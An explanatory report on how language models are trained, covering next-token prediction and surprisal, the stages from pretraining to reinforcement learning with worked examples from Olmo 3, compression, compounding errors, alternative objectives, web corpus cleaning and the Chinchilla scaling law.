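# Next-token prediction as the main training signal of AI models, and what reinforcement learning environments add

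## The stages of training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. These models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as programs that write software or search the web for users. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, which start out random and change during training. Most of the training is next-token prediction, which developers run over trillions of words of existing text. In a shorter phase afterwards, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks in settings called RL environments, and training adjusts the weights based on a score for each attempt.

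### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

Before a model can use a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each one has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers also cut sound and images into tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens. At every position in a text, the model gives each of these tokens a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

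Take the words "Water boils at 100 degrees" somewhere in the middle of a web page. A model might give the five tokens these probabilities, which are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| boils | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| at | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 100 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| degrees | 1/2 | 1 bit |

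Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. "Water" has a surprisal of ten bits because many other tokens could have appeared there. "At" is easy to predict after "Water boils". The token "100" has plausible alternatives, such as "212" on an American page, but a model with no information about water would have spread its probability over far more numbers.

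The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model had to predict:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

For the five tokens above, the loss is 20 bits divided by 5, or 4 bits per token. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which give smaller figures for the same loss because one natural unit is about 1.44 bits. Liu and colleagues report that their model's loss dropped sharply at first and then slowly, to roughly 1.7 natural units (about 2.5 bits) per token at the end of pretraining. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 17 bits per token.

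Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because each token in the text is the correct answer to a prediction from the tokens before it. Since the whole passage already exists, the model can predict every position in one pass, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position. A passage of 8,193 tokens yields 8,192 predictions. If the model predicts one token poorly, it still gets the true token as input when it predicts the next. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from whatever it has written itself.

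### What a gradient update does to the weights

Once the model has made its predictions for a batch of text, the training software works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were very slightly larger. The list of these slopes is the gradient. A gradient update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

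The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real optimizers also adjust the step size for each weight, but the idea is the same.) After an update on the example, "100" is slightly more probable after "Water boils at", and the alternatives are slightly less probable. Because the network uses the same weights in every context, its predictions also shift a little in other texts about boiling, temperature, or anything else that depends on those weights. The network learns the boiling point of water through a very large number of these small updates, most of them from other sentences, and not from an engineer storing the fact at a particular location.

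### The stages in order

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they train them. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the systems whose data and methods remain opaque. This section therefore uses an open model as its worked example, the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released its data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. The table compares its training stages with those of Liu and colleagues' Instella-MoE, a smaller model from September 2026. The attempt counts are the published number of steps multiplied by the published number of attempts per step.

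| Stage | Olmo 3 32B | Instella-MoE | Signal that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens | Surprisal of each token |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | Three runs of about 100 billion tokens | Surprisal of each token |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | About 214 billion tokens | Surprisal of each token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.2 billion tokens | About 2.9 million examples, then 512,000 selected ones | Surprisal of the assistant's tokens |
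| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | 150,000 pairs of answers | Which answer of the two is better |
| Reinforcement learning | 768,000 attempts | About 717,000 attempts | One reward per attempt |

Pretraining uses the broadest data of any stage. Web pages make up about three quarters of the Olmo 3 mix, and academic PDFs make up another 14 per cent. The rest is program code, mathematics and a small amount of Wikipedia. Each gradient update on the 32B model uses about 8.4 million tokens, so training on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 656,000 updates. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has not been specifically trained to be helpful or to follow instructions.

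Midtraining keeps the same objective and changes the data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the ZGCM Team on an open model with about 7 billion weights, describes it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Olmo 3's midtraining mix combines the best of the pretraining data with mathematics and code problems, question-and-answer pairs, instructions, and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice on the 32B model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights. The model's average score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and on code from 29.8 to 39.7. These are large gains for the amount of training, since each run was less than 2 per cent as long as pretraining. Some of the improvement may come from the format of the data, though. Ettinger and colleagues warn that task-like data has an outsized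 effect on test results, which is one reason they kept it out of pretraining.

The long-context extension that follows continues next-token prediction on passages of up to 65,536 tokens, instead of 8,192, so that the model can handle long documents. This stage reversed some of Olmo 3's earlier gains in mathematics, lowering its score to 61.4. Ettinger and colleagues release the resulting model as Olmo 3 Base. The term "base model" is used loosely, but here it means a model after pretraining and before any training to follow instructions or earn rewards, with or without the midtraining that many developers now include.

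The boundaries between stages depend partly on how each team labels them. The ZGCM Team count midtraining as part of pretraining, while *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) counts it as the first part of post-training, the common name for everything after the base model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has no stage called midtraining but describes a similar sequence: 10 trillion tokens of general text, 1 trillion from the same corpus under a stricter quality filter, and 0.9 trillion that lengthen the context and add reasoning and agent data. The sizes of the stages also vary. ZGCM-1 had about 4.2 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 600 billion of midtraining. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 3.2 trillion for midtraining, with only 37.5 billion unique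 tokens for post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer users by showing it conversations with the wanted behaviour. For Olmo 3, these contain long passages of reasoning before the answer, which other language models generated and Ettinger and colleagues filtered. The training signal is still surprisal, but the software normally masks the user's words, meaning it leaves them out of the loss, so that the model learns to write only the replies. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, the mix holds 66.7 million conversational turns, of which 23.5 million count towards the loss. The figure of 45.2 billion tokens for Olmo 3 probably also includes text that does not count towards the loss, since *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which builds on Olmo 3's figures, includes the masked prompts in its totals.

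Many recipes then add preference tuning. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and the update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In the pairs that Liu and colleagues used, a model with 32 billion weights wrote the better answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the worse. This stage is not classed as reinforcement learning in this report because the model being trained writes neither answer.

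Reinforcement learning starts from prompts without example answers. An attempt is one try at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or action. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each attempt a number called the reward. For Olmo 3, the graders checked mathematical answers, ran test cases on code, and verified that replies followed checkable instructions. For open-ended chat, where no such check exists, a second language model compared the reply with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, and the update made the attempts that scored well relative to the others more probable.

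*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later stages of training on OLMo 2 1B, a small, earlier model, and the training signal changes between stages. Midtraining minimises cross-entropy, and fine-tuning does the same on the assistant's tokens. The RL stages use ten times the score from an automatic checker as the reward. Every stage changes the weights through gradient updates, but in RL those updates make the model's own text more or less probable.

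What comes out of this last stage is the finished Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues later let the RL run go on from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Scores for the 32B model, in per cent, give some idea of what each stage changed:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
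| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Instruction following, which had its own grader, nearly doubled in score between preference tuning and the end of the longer run. Competition mathematics also improved, though the model had reached most of its final level before RL began. Broad knowledge hardly changed, and factual recall got worse. These results come from one model and one training recipe, but they fit the idea that RL changes how a model uses its knowledge more than how much it knows.

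Training by prediction is much larger in scale than training by reward. Pretraining gave Olmo 3 32B roughly seven million scored predictions for every attempt that a grader scored in the original RL run, and Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's share of all computing at over 90 per cent. But RL also takes substantial computing. Extending the run from 750 to 2,300 steps occupied 224 processors for 21 days, about 12 per cent of the processor time that pretraining took, and raised the model's IFBench score by 20 points. Two things therefore need explaining: why prediction supplies most of the signal from which a model learns, and what reward adds that the model had not already learned from prediction.

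## Why predicting the next token is an efficient training signal

Next-token prediction needs no human labels, but neither does training a model to fill in blanks or restore corrupted passages, and researchers have tried both. The case for choosing next-token prediction rests on how much a model learns from it for a given amount of computing, and it starts with a rule of elementary probability.

### The chain rule

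By the chain rule, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens equals the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". With the illustrative probabilities for "Water boils at 100 degrees", the product is 1/1,024 × 1/64 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,048,576. That is 2 to the power of −20, and the five surprisals also add up to 20 bits. Because logarithms turn the product into a sum, training can score each token separately, and the scores add up to a score for the whole document.

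The chain rule is exact for any text. A poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, but some set of next-token probabilities would still reproduce the poet's work perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) discusses this argument as the most tempting defence of the method. The argument shows that a perfect next-token predictor could represent any kind of writing, but not that training will find that predictor. The chain rule also holds for every order of the tokens, including right to left, so any reason to prefer reading order has to come from experiments.

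### A prediction at every position

Teacher forcing means giving the model the true earlier text during training, regardless of what it predicted. This lets the model predict every position in one pass. Generation is slower because the model must produce each token before it can predict the next.

Masked prediction makes less use of each passage than next-token prediction does. It resembles Wilson Taylor's cloze test of 1953, in which readers filled in blanks that replaced every fifth word. The software that trained Google's BERT (2018) selected 15 per cent of the tokens, hid most of them, and scored the model only at the selected positions. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, points out that the other 85 per cent produced no loss. A passage of 8,192 tokens would therefore yield about 1,200 predictions.

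BERT still beat OpenAI's first GPT, a next-token predictor, on a standard set of language tests. It could use the words on both sides of a gap, which helps when the task is to classify a finished text. ELECTRA (2020) kept the two-sided context but was trained to identify whether the token at each position was original or a substitute. According to the same essay, its large version matched an improved BERT with roughly a quarter of the pretraining compute. This suggests that scoring every position makes training much more efficient. The benefit is probably not proportional to the number of positions, though, since experiments with Google's T5 (2019) showed that the share of hidden tokens hardly mattered. Next-token prediction also had the practical advantage of training a model to write, which was the ability developers wanted most after GPT-3 (2020) performed many tasks from a prompt alone.

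### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. The method is arithmetic coding, which represents a message as a number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides that interval among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability, and keeps the stretch belonging to the actual token. It then divides that stretch in the same way for the next token, and so on. Suppose the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2:

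| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Width of the remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/128 |

Any number inside the final interval identifies all four tokens. Since 128 is 2 to the power of 7, specifying one takes about 7 binary digits, the same as 1 + 2 + 3 + 1. The receiver runs the same model, draws the same intervals, and reads off the tokens. Rounding adds only about one binary digit to the whole message, however long it is. The size of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the sum of the surprisals, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. Lowering the cross-entropy loss on a text shortens its compressed file.

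In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by showing people about 100 characters of a passage and counting how many guesses they needed to get the next one. *The Objective Wars* gives his estimate of the uncertainty as roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. For someone who knew only that the alphabet had 27 symbols, it would be 4.75 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to about 4.1, and knowing which groups of three letters are common reduces it to 3.3. The rest of the reduction came from what readers knew about words, grammar and the subject.

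*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used large language models to compress data with arithmetic coding. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip. That is about 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range, but the comparison is loose because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it also compressed image patches to 48.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent for Chinchilla, which disagrees with its results table, but both sets of figures are better than those for PNG and FLAC.) A small model that Delétang and colleagues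 trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images. They attribute the larger models' better results to in-context learning, in which a model learns the patterns of unfamiliar data as it reads, without any change to its weights.

These percentages don't include the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so if the receiver needs a copy of them, the "compressed" gigabyte grows to about 14,000 per cent of its original size. Another way of counting fits training better. The sender and receiver could start with the same untrained model and training program, then update their copies identically after each batch. The sender would transmit only the program and the compressed data for each batch, since the receiver would rebuild the weights by training its own copy. Under this method, a model that learns faster produces a shorter file. Delétang and colleagues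 describe this approach but did not use it, because both sides would have to run the whole training process.

### One loss and many skills

Predicting the tokens in a large corpus requires many different skills. Completing "17 × 6 =" requires multiplication, completing "the French word for bread is" requires vocabulary, and predicting the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel may require piecing together the clues. Better predictions in any of these cases lower the same loss, so developers do not have to list the skills in advance. OpenAI's first GPT set records on 9 of 12 language tasks after a little further training on each. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were larger networks trained on more data with the same objective, and they could do many tasks from a prompt alone.

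Better predictors tend to do better on tests, though it is harder to establish that good prediction amounts to understanding. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) used pretrained models to compress text from outside sources, and argues that the relation between compression and intelligence is linear. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model with equal compute. At the three largest budgets, ranking the models by loss gave the same order as ranking them by average accuracy on eight benchmarks. *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) derives bounds on how well prediction carries over to new text. These bounds depend on the number of training sequences, their length, and the number of weights.

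But a model can lack a skill and still have a low average loss. If one token in a thousand requires a certain kind of reasoning, and a model without it has a loss 5 bits higher on each of those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.005 bits per token, about 0.2 per cent of the final loss reported for Instella-MoE. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues in which language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of web text. Those models were far worse than people at many other things, and their advantage may have come from having stored more facts. Low loss is therefore good evidence of broad competence but weak evidence about any particular ability, especially one that affects few tokens.

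### Errors that compound during generation

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate one token at a time will inevitably fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)ⁿ of being error-free. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a 200-token answer has only a 13 per cent chance of being error-free.

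LeCun's formula assumes that every token is equally likely to spoil the answer and that no error can be corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects both assumptions. It cites a measurement in which only about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depended meaningfully on distant context. If only those tokens, 18 of the 200, could spoil the answer, each with the same 1 per cent risk, the success rate would be 83 per cent. The paper does not fit its own formula to data, so its predicted curve remains a hypothesis. But models do correct earlier errors, which LeCun's formula rules out.

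*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time.

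The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because of the model's own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more mistakes into the earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for larger models. They suspect that next-token training is responsible, since a model trained to continue text in keeping with its context may follow mistakes with more mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately after correct digits than after wrong ones, although the last digit did not depend on the others. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than independent errors would. For models answering directly, LeCun's formula can therefore underestimate how quickly errors accumulate.

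Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps of the task in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. All of these models generate text token by token, so that cannot be what limited the weaker ones. Small gains in accuracy per step also let a model complete much longer tasks. Under LeCun's own assumptions, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time has the same chance of completing about 693.

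### When the true prefix gives away the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing sometimes fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. This is a different problem from compounding errors, because the compounding argument assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor.

One example is a path-finding puzzle called the path-star task. Several chains of numbered nodes lead away from a starting node. The model receives all the links in shuffled order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the chain that reaches the goal. Suppose the chains are 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→2→5, and the goal is 5. The correct answer is 7, 8, 2, 5. Only the 8 is difficult, because choosing it requires tracing the path back from the goal.

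During training, the model receives 7 and 8 as input when it has to predict 2, so it can look up the link that starts at 8 and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned to look up links, predicting the later tokens no longer helps it learn to trace the path. It can then learn this only from predicting the 8, which is difficult because the method has several steps and getting some of them right does not make the answer any more likely to be correct.

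Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and an alternative called Mamba on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right chain about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two chains and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that node's chain to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the path in reverse order largely fixed the problem. Hiding the true path from the input, so that the model had to predict all of it from the graph, also worked on some of the easier graphs, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this second remedy was inconsistent.

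*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the broader conclusion that next-token prediction cannot teach the task. Hiding or replacing some of the true tokens in the input let models learn small versions of the task with otherwise standard next-token training. The method struggled as the chains became longer or more numerous, but Frydenlund argues that any success refutes the conclusion. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changed only the training data, inserting a later part of the path as a hint before the answer, and this also helped.

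The failure depends on an unusual arrangement in which the hardest token comes first and nothing before it shows how to work it out. Worked solutions in ordinary text often supply the missing steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models could have the same trouble learning to plan stories, since a writer may decide on the ending before writing the beginning, but they did not test this.

### Predicting several tokens at once

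One proposed remedy is multi-token prediction, which adds small output modules, or heads, that predict tokens further ahead. The losses from these heads are added to the usual next-token loss. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that multi-token prediction beat next-token prediction on path-finding and on number and logic puzzles. They also proved that it leads a simplified transformer to trace the path backwards from the goal.

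The benefit is much smaller on ordinary text. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) trained models with 1.2 billion weights on the same 31.5 billion tokens. Perplexity, in the table below, is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The code and mathematics scores are for models trained further on those subjects.

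| Measure | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Teoh's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests, % | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| HumanEval coding tasks solved within 64 attempts, % | 39.02 | 40.85 | 43.90 |
| GSM8K school mathematics, % | 47.69 | 48.60 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 competition mathematics, % | 24.80 | 23.20 | 25.00 |
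| Billions of operations per training token | 8.16 | 10.28 | 10.28 |

Standard multi-token prediction made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token, left its average accuracy unchanged, and helped somewhat with code. It also used 26 per cent more compute per token. The comparison therefore favours multi-token prediction, because with the same compute the next-token model could have trained on about a quarter more text. Multi-token prediction did no better in smaller models. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, found that it slightly lowered the average score under identical training conditions, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that it made next-token predictions significantly worse.

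Teoh attributes much of the problem to the training target. A head that predicts several tokens ahead is normally trained to match the token that actually appeared, which may have been impossible to foresee. In Teoh's variant, the head is trained to match the main model's own next-token probabilities for that position, which the model calculates after seeing more of the text. The extra heads therefore still rely on ordinary next-token prediction for their targets. This change improved most of the results.

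Many developers use multi-token prediction anyway, and Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. A major reason is that it speeds up generation. The extra heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. In Teoh's tests with a 1.2-billion-weight model, this made generation about 1.7 times faster.

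### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models depart further from reading order. In the common masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens. To generate text, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, often many per step. Wang and colleagues cite open models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models with similar accuracy.

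An influential 2025 study found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much training compute as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this figure and got 17.8 times with a similar method. That method scores the diffusion model as if it filled in tokens in a random order, but in practice it starts with the tokens it is most confident about. When Wang and colleagues scored the same models in the order they use in practice, the gap fell to 12.8 times.

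Wang and colleagues then trained models that work through the text from left to right in blocks, using diffusion only within each block. With this change and a more efficient architecture, the gap fell to 7.8 times for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of 4. A block of one token would amount to next-token prediction, so the gap shrank as the models came closer to it. These results provide experimental support for reading order, which the chain rule could not. They conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

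The experiments were small. The main comparison used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model, while pretraining Olmo 3 32B took roughly ten thousand times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. But the gap persisted in a check at three times the compute of the main comparison.

All of these comparisons assume plentiful fresh text. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook next-token models when both trained repeatedly on the same limited data. This is likely because diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same passage keeps producing new prediction problems, while next-token training repeats the same ones. Next-token prediction therefore needs less compute to learn from text that a model has not seen before, but this advantage could shrink or disappear if developers run short of new text.

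## How text corpora are built, how loss falls with scale, and how much text is left

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007, with more than 250 billion pages. Much of the archive is navigation menus, spam, gibberish and duplicate pages, and developers discard most of it before training.

### From web page to training token

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) tested the steps of this cleaning one at a time while building FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. For each step, they trained models with 1.71 billion weights that differed only in their data, then compared the models' average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

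Common Crawl stores the raw HTML of web pages, in which menus, adverts and cookie notices surround the main text. It also offers a text-only version, but this keeps too much of the clutter. Models learned more when Penedo and colleagues extracted the text from the HTML themselves. A blocklist then removes adult sites, a small classifier discards pages that are probably not in English, and simple rules drop pages that repeat themselves or look like gibberish.

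The recipe may also appear on other sites, and in many snapshots of the same site. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the software uses a shortcut called MinHash. It cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, and a hash function turns each run into a number. The software keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals s, the share of their combined runs that appear in both. FineWeb's software repeats this with 112 hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in any group:

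chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share half their runs of text have a 5 per cent chance of matching. The chance rises to 77 per cent for pages that share three quarters of their runs, and to over 99.9 per cent for pages that share nine tenths.

Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots left 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models. Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013, which had lost about 90 per cent of its text because the same pages appeared in later snapshots. A model trained on the remaining 10 per cent did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more adverts and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and so were removed as duplicates. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

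| Step | Tokens left | Effect on the test models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, language and quality rules | About 36 trillion | Higher average score |
| Removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Level with RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus |
| Rules from Google's C4 corpus and three new ones | 15 trillion | Better than C4; the new rules added about 1 per cent |
| Keeping only educational pages | 1.3 trillion | MMLU rose from 33 to 37 per cent, and ARC (school science) from 46 to 57 |

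In the last step, a large language model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching at school level. Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier on these ratings, ran it over the whole corpus, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of the filtered text reached an MMLU score that took about 300 billion tokens of the next best open corpus to match. But the filter made models worse at predicting forums and general web text. "Quality" here means usefulness for academic tests, and Penedo and colleagues did not check how the models behaved as chat assistants.

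Ettinger and colleagues cut even more when they built the corpus for Olmo 3. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.8 billion after applying rules like those above. Two thirds of these were exact copies of others. Removing these and the near-copies left 9.7 billion documents, or about 8 trillion tokens.

This removed duplicates across all snapshots, which had not helped FineWeb. Ettinger and colleagues agree that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they deliberately repeated some text afterwards. They sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, repeated the best text up to seven times and left out the worst. In one test, repeating the top 5 per cent of the pool worked better than using the whole top quarter once.

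Developers must then decide how to mix the web text with other sources. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models (30 million weights each) on different mixtures. They fitted a formula that predicted test results from the mixture, then used it to find the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture raised the share of web text about science and software. In models with a billion weights, it lowered the average surprisal of correct answers by 0.056 bits per byte of text, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse.

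| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the Olmo 3 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion |

The mix therefore repeats code about three times and mathematical pages more than four times. It has no separate collection of published books. Newer corpora are built in much the same way. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its training data includes English and Chinese web pages up to October 2025 and was filtered using two filters based on language models.

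### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula described the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and data because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

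The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Their fitting software had stopped too early, and they had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

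L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

Loss is measured in nats per token. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model, Chinchilla, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The first row below applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla's size and data, and the other rows double one quantity at a time.

| Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
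| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.082 | 0.058 | 1.957 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.064 | 0.075 | 1.956 |

Doubling the data cuts the data term by 22 per cent but the whole loss by less than 1 per cent. The gain is 0.017 nats, or about 0.024 bits, per token. This gain accumulates over a document, so the improved model would give a typical text of 1,000 tokens a probability about 20 million times higher.

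The value of E, 1.8172, applies only to the text and tokenizer in these experiments. Instella-MoE's final loss of about 1.7 is lower, but it does not contradict the formula because its tokens and corpus were different.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model has to train on less text. The lowest loss comes where a small percentage increase in either quantity would help equally:

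α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.0283 and the right side is 0.0275, so the model was almost exactly balanced, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. The erroneous coefficients implied a best ratio of about 70, which disagreed with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla and with the estimates from their two other methods.

Even the corrected numbers are uncertain. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the drop in loss from doubling Chinchilla's data, and the standard error of B is more than half of B. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible curves fitted the Chinchilla data better, though they led to similar advice on balancing size and data. *Skaling* (2026) tested a different formula that, on one large set of training runs, more than halved the error in predicting the loss of models trained on more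 data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results held under three ways of counting the models' weights. The advice to increase size and data together is therefore better supported than any exact prediction of loss. The best ratio of data to size also depends on the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better data required fewer tokens per weight.

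### Why developers train far past the optimum

Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on about 170 tokens per weight. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio in current practice as high as 2,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had asked how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of training, but a company that serves a model to millions of users also pays for every token the model reads or writes, and that cost grows with the number of weights.

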